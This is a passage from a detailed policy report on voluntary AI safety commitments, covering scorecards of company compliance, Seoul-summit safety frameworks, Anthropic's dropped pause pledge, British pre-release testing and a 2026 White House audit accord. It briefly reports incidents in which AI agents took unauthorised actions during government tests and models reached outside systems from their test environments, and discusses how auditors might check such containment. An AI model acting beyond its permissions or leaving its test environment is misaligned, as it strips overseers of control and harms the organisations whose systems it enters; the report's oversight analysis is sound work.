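| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 0 |
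| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Help with major social problems | 3 | 35% | 5 |

The 92% average for watermarks is inflated because eight companies offered no flagship model that made audio or images, and each received all four points by default. The other eight averaged 84%. Across the whole study, companies received 36 of their 256 points by default in this way, and excluding those cases lowers the overall average to just under 50%.

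Companies did best on promises that were easy to keep. All sixteen described what their models could do, which they would want to advertise anyway, but only five published safety evaluations that met the study's standard, which required tests for severe dangers. All sixteen earned a point for joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had lasting agreements to share non-public information with the government, which gave the institute access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens to understand AI.

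### What the scores leave open

A zero means that Wang and colleagues did not find enough public evidence that a company kept its promise. The company may have kept it without saying so, and may have good reasons not to publish more, since a detailed account of how it protects its model weights could help someone steal them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. But the red-teaming commitment also includes a promise to disclose testing procedures, so silence on either of these two commitments comes close to a breach.

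The scope clause matters even there, because few of the sixteen flagship models were ever ahead of the whole industry. The July wording therefore did not commit many companies to red-team or report on the model that the study examined. The September wording covers more of these models.

The scoring was sometimes stricter than the commitments themselves. Under the fourth commitment, a company could either set up rewards for finding flaws in its AI or add AI systems to an existing reward scheme. Wang and colleagues scored these alternatives as two separate indicators, so Google, Meta, Amazon and Adobe each got half marks for doing one of them. So did Inflection, which had no existing scheme to extend and started a new one. If either alternative is enough, eight of the sixteen companies kept this commitment, and the average score rises from 34% to 50%. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming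 exercises but got no credit for them because it didn't show that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security.

Elsewhere the marking was generous. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in one event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. Meta earned the point for protecting children through partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues chose to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted those steps.

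Relying on companies' own accounts also hides poor work. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming based on its report on o1. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first signing, repeats a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into a single week. The article also criticizes OpenAI's reward scheme for excluding problems with its models, whereas Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI credit for including them. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks the companies' safety work, told Transformer that most of them were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. His assessment implies more compliance than the 53% score does, but of lower quality.

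The scores also can't show what the companies would have done if they hadn't signed. King and Lenox compared members of the chemical industry's programme with non-members, but Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once. Some of the credited work clearly wasn't a result of the commitments. Meta's points for climate research and for AI education are based on documents from 2022, and Salesforce's point for protecting children is based on one from 2019.

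Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review had the same difficulty in 2024, when she asked the first seven companies what they had done. All but Inflection replied. The Benton Institute's summary of her findings, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, reports that companies were doing more red-teaming and watermarking, but that it wasn't clear what the commitments had changed. The best sign of an effect may be the Frontier Model Forum. Ee and O'Brien note that its founders announced it five days after the White House ceremony, where they had promised to create or join such a body. The founders may have planned it already.

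### Recommendations and later checks

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments:

- **Be precise.** Each commitment should name its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. "Protecting children" can mean blocking abusive images or limiting how young children use chatbots.
- **Fit the company.** Securing model weights means little for a firm that builds few models of its own. Commitments should suit either a particular company or one stage of the supply chain.
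- **Let the public check.** Companies could, for example, publish a report six months after signing that sets out what they did for each promise and whether they changed anything because of it.

The White House had partly followed this advice by 2024. In a separate set of commitments on AI-made sexual images, Meta and Microsoft accepted different duties that reflected the platforms they run.

A promise to publish reports would help most with companies that stay silent, because failing to report would clearly break it. The reports would do less to show whether the commitments changed anything, since a company can list work it had already planned. Companies would also still be assessing themselves, a weakness that the external auditor in the September 2026 accord could address.

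Wang and colleagues praise one existing example, a web page on which Anthropic matched its promises to its actions. The version that Anthropic (2024) published that November grouped the promises by theme because the voluntary schemes it had joined overlapped so much. Around the start of March 2025, the company deleted several of the 2023 commitments from its website without notice, according to The Midas Project, a watchdog group cited in OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. The deleted promises included sharing information on AI risks and research on bias. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark then said that the company still intended to honour its commitments, as People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported. Anthropic was still updating its page on voluntary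 commitments in July 2026. The episode shows how easily a company can take the public record of a promise offline, though not that Anthropic broke one.

Nobody appears to have rescored the sixteen companies on the 2023 commitments. The Brennan Center for Justice (2025), a policy institute at New York University, wrote to signatories in December 2024 asking them to describe their own progress. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later scoring exercise. It assessed the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 Seoul summit, which involved a different set of promises, so its results can't be compared with the 53%.

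The gap matters because the political setting changed three weeks after the study's cut-off date. Before President Trump returned to office, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop she expected companies to face less federal pressure and to make safety a lower priority. The scores describe how companies behaved while the administration that had asked for the promises was still in power, so they don't show whether her prediction was right.

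## The 2024 Seoul commitments and company safety frameworks

The companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 promised to test their models, but did not promise to hold one back if a test went badly. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which dealt with this gap. Sixteen companies signed at the Seoul summit, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. By 7 February 2025 the total had reached twenty, according to the British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

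### What the signatories promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, gives the original text. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company would:

- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how it chose them;
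- check how close its models were to those thresholds, before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- describe the safeguards that would keep the risk below the thresholds;
- lay down in advance what it would do if a model reached one.

The strongest promise is not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard can make it acceptable. Development matters as well as deployment, because thieves can steal a model even if its maker never releases it.

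The companies kept a good deal of freedom. They choose their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and can withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. Their approaches "may evolve in the future", provided they publish the changes and the reasons. That clause covers all eight numbered paragraphs of the text, including the one with the promise not to develop or deploy. A company could read it as permission to drop the promise if it explains why publicly. On a stricter reading, only the method may change, and nobody has the authority to settle the question.

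### How an "if-then" rule works

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul commitments, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy's principle as a conditional commitment to apply stricter safeguards if a model passes a certain level of capability. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely open because it could not yet specify safeguards for models several generations away.

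Take the danger that a model helps someone to make a biological weapon. Under version 2.2 of the policy, which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, the rule worked roughly as follows, according to Stelling and colleagues:

1. Anthropic tested its models at fixed intervals and again after a set increase in computation. Testers allowed for the extra training and tools that an attacker could easily obtain, since a bare model may look weaker than it is.
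2. Staff wrote a capability report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy, decided from it whether the model needed stronger protection.
3. If it did, ASL-3 applied. Anthropic had to make it highly unlikely that people with realistic resources could consistently get answers that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe.
4. Staff wrote a second report on whether the safeguards met that standard. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, received both reports.
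5. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to pause.

Anthropic's pledge to pause was its version of the Seoul promise. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, summarises it as a commitment to stop development and deployment if adequate safeguards could not be in place before the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which was a little softer. Anthropic wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind.

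Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025. To meet the standard, it built classifiers, separate programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers, to block material on chemical and biological weapons. The safeguards worked, but determining whether a model was dangerous enough to require them proved much harder. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, though passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. It applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

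The difficulty remained in November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the company's evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the model-assisted work without the model, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's second biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what number would have counted as reaching it.

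Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's separate decision that the model had not reached a threshold for autonomy. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. That estimate referred to an internal model somewhat different from the one on sale, so it doesn't settle the matter. But informed readers can disagree about whether the same evidence shows that a model has reached a threshold, and under the policy Anthropic decides.

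A company may still release a model that has reached a threshold. OpenAI's framework has two main levels, High and Critical. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found in November 2026 that both models had reached Critical for cybersecurity, and released them with what it described as its strongest safeguards yet. In the framework that Stelling and colleagues had assessed earlier, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at critical thresholds, and they discuss halting as a way of waiting until controls are good enough. Whether the release fits that promise depends on how good the new safeguards are, which OpenAI mainly judged itself.

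Companies also differ over what is intolerable. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No company states what probability of such harm it would accept, so it is unclear whether a one-in-a-million chance would be enough to stop a model, or even a one-in-ten chance.

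### Who published a framework

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. Their revised study, which mentions events of February 2026, still lists twelve. Eight of the twenty signatories are not on the list. Six of them have published no framework: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and the three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI. The other two, IBM and Samsung, published what METR (2025) calls "similar documents" after Seoul. METR does not include these among the frameworks it analyses, but counting them would bring the total to fourteen.

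Some of the twelve companies that published frameworks did so late. xAI's final version came out in August 2025, six months after the deadline. The commitments called for a framework from every signatory, and Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, wrote one. This weakens an argument that the companies that published nothing might make, which is that the commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and that theirs don't.

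Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed separate domestic commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). They pledged to assess safety before release and to keep testing afterwards. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025. The passages that Zhang and colleagues quote contain no thresholds and no promise to stop. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication, but did not publish the results.

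The nearest Chinese equivalent to a Seoul framework comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025 sets "yellow lines" that call for more protection and oversight, and "red lines" that can trigger limits on further development or release. The two organisations offer it as a model for developers to adopt. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make such frameworks compulsory for frontier developers, as California and New York have done.

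### What the frameworks contain

The number of frameworks doesn't show whether they commit companies to anything, so Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governance (who decides and who checks).

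Companies scored between 0% and 100% on each criterion. A company that wrote "we will" scored higher than one that wrote "we may consider". Meta got 75% on describing how much risk it will accept because it listed the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind got 10% on the same criterion for referring to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two others reviewed every score.

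| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
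| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best practice of every peer combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

Stelling and colleagues calculated the bottom row as a weighted sum of the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score three times the median. Companies have the most to copy from each other on governance. G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, is the only one of the twelve with a dedicated management committee on AI risk, and Anthropic is the only one with a clearly described executive officer for it. The remaining 46 points are for commitments that no company has fully made. For instance, none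 of the twelve has committed to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

The scores most relevant to the Seoul commitments are those for having a clear policy to halt development when safeguards fall short. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI got the highest score, 50%, and the other eight companies got 25% or less. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Meta's promise to stop applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so it doesn't apply if a rival's model already makes the same attack possible. Anthropic and OpenAI had a related exception that let them judge their safeguards against what competitors were doing. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection.

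The scores measure what the frameworks promise, not how safe the models are, so Anthropic's 34% does not mean that its models are four times as safe as Cohere's. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, and Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation. Like the White House scores, these miss good practice that a company doesn't publish. They also give credit for promises that a company doesn't keep. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. The scoring also rewards a company for having a threshold even if the threshold is far too high to catch anything.

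Small differences in rank mean little. Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind here, while AI Lab Watch, which rates companies on more than their frameworks, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also helped G42 write the framework that ranked third, as the study discloses. But a low score does mean that an outsider who reads the framework can't predict what the company will do when a model turns out to be dangerous, or show afterwards that it broke its commitments. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better suited to improving risk management inside a company than to holding it to account.

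### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its framework, which had the highest score, with version 3.0, which no longer contains the commitment to pause. Firstpost reports that Anthropic confirmed the change to Business Insider and attributed it to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The company's own announcement describes a move to "more realistic unilateral commitments" and doesn't use the word "pause".

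Anthropic gives several reasons in that announcement. The ambiguous thresholds had weakened its case for action by other companies and governments. Governments had moved slowly, and politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. One company might be unable to reach the higher safety levels alone. In a report, RAND, an American research institute, describes security that could stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and says it would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic says it could have made compliance easy by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

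*Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the new policy's further argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the result could be "a world that is less safe". Critics of voluntary commitments had long predicted that careful companies would give up their limits for this reason, and Anthropic used the same reasoning to justify narrowing its pledge.

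Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires the company to publish:

- a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals that Anthropic describes as public targets "rather than being hard commitments" and against which it will grade itself;
- a Risk Report every three to six months, which explains the dangers of its models, the safeguards against them and any gap between its own measures and its recommendations for the industry.

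In some circumstances, outside experts must review the Risk Report with little or nothing redacted and publish their assessment. Anthropic's models did not yet require this in February 2026, though the company was running trials. These changes make it more likely that outsiders will notice a failure, but Anthropic also weakened the consequence it had set for itself, from a halt in training to a poor grade.

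Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company considered the commitment broken, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't, and thinks press accounts blaming competition were not wrong but left a lot out.

In Anthropic's favour, the Seoul text allows companies to revise their approaches if they publish their reasons, and Anthropic published its reasons at length. By contrast, xAI removed specific capability thresholds from its draft framework, and Grok 4, released a month before the final version, exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. Anthropic also says its old policy had real effects, such as pushing it to build its classifiers. Outsiders can confirm that the classifiers exist, but not that Anthropic wouldn't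 have built them without the policy.

The timing is harder to defend. By its own account, Anthropic restructured the policy "before we reach these higher levels" because it doubted that it could comply at those levels. Changing the rule openly was more honest than breaking it silently, but it also meant that the promise never had to stop a model the company wanted to build, since Anthropic's account mentions no pause under the old policy. Anthropic has kept changing the policy, and lists versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 as taking effect between early April and late May 2026.

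### Voluntary testing in Britain

Frameworks leave a company to judge its own models, so outside testing is important. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests models before and after release, and developers use its findings to strengthen their safeguards, according to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. AISI relies on companies to provide their models voluntarily.

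The arrangement has produced results that companies might not have published themselves. In April 2026 AISI reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete its simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In August its testers caught agents from Anthropic and OpenAI taking unauthorised actions in its laboratory. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* recounts both episodes and the Financial Times' report that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. Anthropic had reportedly given comparable American organisations access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

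Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports both sides' later explanations. Anthropic said that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had not had access, but said that it still tested some of the world's most capable models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The two accounts are consistent about what happened, but Anthropic's doesn't fully explain why AISI had no access, since Mythos had been a restricted product from the start and AISI still got the preview in April.

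A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which the two companies had launched two days earlier. A US official said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says that the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. That fits the US official's remark, but Anthropic's published explanation doesn't mention the request.

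Washington soon reversed its position, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted this as a sign of a softer attitude to international safety work, while LBC credits lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. AISI then tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, draws on its pre-deployment testing.

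Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent", partly because AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart. But Anthropic does not seem to have broken its Seoul commitments. Under these, companies consider, "as appropriate", results from outside evaluators such as independent testers, their home governments and other bodies those governments think suitable. Anthropic's home government is the United States, and the commitments gave Britain no right to see the model, even though Britain had helped to announce them.

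Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth", and called for compulsory independent testing. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would have had little effect on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to organisations in the United States.

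## The September 2026 White House accord and the calls for binding law

No US federal law requires outside testing of frontier models either. On 29 September 2026, five days after Politico reported on the British testing dispute, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose promises include outside checks. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, now owned by his rocket company SpaceX. The accord is subtitled Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The same day, Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

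### What the six companies signed

The accord fills one page and has 308 words, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter commentary. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the text, which describes four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developer intends, during both training and deployment. They should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways".
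2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Infosecurity Magazine links the clause on hacking to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, whose models had reached outside systems during tests. Banks and listed companies already use the accord's wider structure for other risks. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the principle behind it is that managers shouldn't be the only people who judge whether their controls work.

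The 2023 White House commitments had no outside audit and gave company boards no role, so the accord is stronger on both points. But it has no equivalent of the earlier promises to publish reports on new models or to protect model weights. Fewer companies signed it. Microsoft and Amazon joined in 2023 but not this time, although Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting.

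According to the National Law Review, the accord lacks legal force, penalties, a federal agency to supervise compliance, a certification process and technical standards for the audits. It also doesn't require publication of the auditors' findings, which go to the board committee. Desai (2026) adds in *Schellman CEO* that it doesn't define who may audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and could gain from stricter rules, but anyone can confirm the gap by reading the accord.

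Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The text mostly describes what companies "should" do, but at the end the companies write that they are committed to these steps whether or not anyone requires them, and that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Zuckerberg also described the accord as "a start". The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions open.

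Critics doubt that it changes much. AI Central asserts that every signatory already operates all four layers. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) makes the more careful claim that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised to. The careful version fits better with what happened next. On 3 December officials met the six companies and agreed dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

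| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Apply its own minimum standards to those safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check whether it is keeping the accord |

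Companies that already had auditors and internal teams for this purpose would not have needed deadlines for getting them. No deadline had passed by early December, so it was too early to know which companies had met them. The first two will be easy to check if the companies name their auditors. The others are looser because each company writes its own minimum standards and the commitment to hold the board meeting is weakly worded. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement, which says only that companies "will aim to" hold it. Auditors also have no deadline for finishing any work.

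In September, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, met the companies in December. It can press them to meet their deadlines, but the promises remain voluntary.

### Government testing under the June order

By the time of the accord, the government was already testing models, also by agreement. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) access to models before release. CAISI is the US AI Safety Institute under a new name, and OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it since 2024. By May it had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Congress had not passed any of the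 bills lawmakers had drafted to give CAISI permanent legal standing, so a later administration could close it without a vote.

Trump added a second route on 2 June, when he signed an executive order on AI and security. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes how this route should work. Federal agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework and a classified benchmark of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. A developer that takes part submits its model, and the National Security Agency, which handles the government's electronic intelligence, decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If so, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners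 together, but the order gives no criteria for choosing them.

Earlier drafts had given the government 90 days. In late May the White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony for a nearly identical order, then abruptly cancelled it. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, attributes the cancellation to overnight pressure from Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Some officials had earlier compared their plans to the system for approving medicines, but neither the May draft nor the final order lets officials create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

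The administration finished the framework in August, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The public still couldn't read it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Lawmakers had already criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", as Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. The Japanese technology site クラウド Watch noted in *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026) that the review excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This gap is odd because a developer can't recall such a model if someone finds a danger after release.

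There is a good reason to keep the benchmark secret: a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers or let developers train their models to score just below the threshold. Keeping the framework secret is harder to defend, because outsiders can't tell what participating companies agreed to do, and so can't check whether they did it. The best public sign that testing is taking place came during the dispute over British access, when a US official said the policy was for US authorities to test every new frontier model first. It is unclear from that remark whether the tests take place under the June order or the CAISI agreements.

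### How an outsider could check the accord

The accord's third layer depends on what an audit consists of. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account. It describes a compliance review, in which an independent outsider judges whether a company follows its own safety framework, and distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough to contain the risk. An auditor who checks whether controls are "operating as intended" is doing a compliance review, so a company with weak controls could pass if it applied them faithfully.

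Reviewers have to turn a promise into something they can measure before they can check it. Homewood and colleagues describe three methods for doing this. The table uses hypothetical questions to apply them to the accord's clause on models that enter outside systems.

| Method | What the reviewer might ask | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade the promise as written | Does the company stop its models from entering outside systems: fully, partly or not at all? | Cheap, and readers can match each grade to a promise | Two reviewers may read the same words differently |
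| Turn it into a list of controls | Is each test environment cut off from the internet? Did a named engineer confirm this before the test? | Clear answers, and the company learns what to fix | Costly to prepare, and a rigid list may miss new dangers |
| Grade the processes for maturity | How well established is the process for isolating tests, from 1 (improvised) to 5 (the best available)? | Encourages steady improvement | Costly, and may undervalue simple one-off repairs |

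Homewood and colleagues illustrate the second method with a safety case, a company's written argument that a model is safe. The objective is to keep the safety case accurate after the model's release, and the controls include two named staff members who monitor it and a quarterly review of possible threats. They illustrate the third method with a promise to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities. At level 1, the company makes few or no forecasts. At level 3, which organisations often choose as their target, it forecasts consistently and managers use the forecasts in decisions.

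The list of controls seems the best fit for the clause on hacking. Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from test environments, and a reviewer can establish whether an environment has an internet connection. Reviewers usually test only a random selection of controls, though, so the size of the selection matters. Suppose that a company has 40 controls, that four of them don't work, and that the reviewer tests ten. The reviewer finds nothing wrong only if all four faulty controls are among the 30 that nobody tested. The chance of that is

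30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 ≈ 0.30.

If the reviewer tests 20 controls instead, the chance of missing all four falls to about 5%.

Reviewers' access to evidence matters as much as how they grade it. They can confirm that a safety committee exists from organisation charts and board minutes. They can check whether staff follow the procedures by reading internal reports and approval emails, and may learn about unwritten habits through interviews. A reviewer would probably need system logs to establish that a model stayed inside its test environment. These logs are among a company's most sensitive records, and Homewood and colleagues take the risk of leaks seriously. They cite a former Amazon Web Services insider who, in their account, noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access data held by the bank Capital One.

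No single type of firm is well suited to the work. Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms highly on compliance reviews, risk management, reputation and handling secrets, but low on knowledge of frontier AI. Specialists such as METR have that knowledge but had never carried out a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues suggest hiring both. One of the paper's contributors works at METR, which could win such contracts, although they openly acknowledge the specialists' lack of experience.

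Auditors also have a conflict of interest when the companies they review pay them, since they want to keep large clients and may sell them other services. Desai gives the example of a firm that helped to design the controls it is now judging. The accord's only barrier to hiring such a firm is the word "independent", which it does not define. A signatory's staff may also keep quiet with reviewers because they fear retaliation or would gain financially from a release.

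Homewood and colleagues describe a minimal and a comprehensive review. In the minimal version, an accounting firm reads organisation charts and similar documents and grades the promises as written. The company announces only that a review took place, and can release models without waiting for the result. The comprehensive version adds AI experts and technical evidence, takes place every year and ends with a published summary, and the company holds back certain actions until it complies in key areas. Either version could arguably satisfy the accord, but the public gains little from findings that only the board sees, so the promise's value to outsiders depends on which version a company chooses.

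By 2025, Anthropic and G42 had already gone further than the accord would, each committing to outside reviews of whether they followed their own frameworks.

### Could the FTC punish a broken promise?

The accord has no penalties of its own, but the FTC could act against a broken promise as deceptive. The agency would have to prove that the promise was misleading and that it was material, meaning likely to affect consumers' choices. It wouldn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

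The accord would help the FTC prove materiality. According to its text, the four layers will give customers and the public confidence that the technology works as intended. A company that signed it would struggle to argue later that its customers didn't care about those layers.

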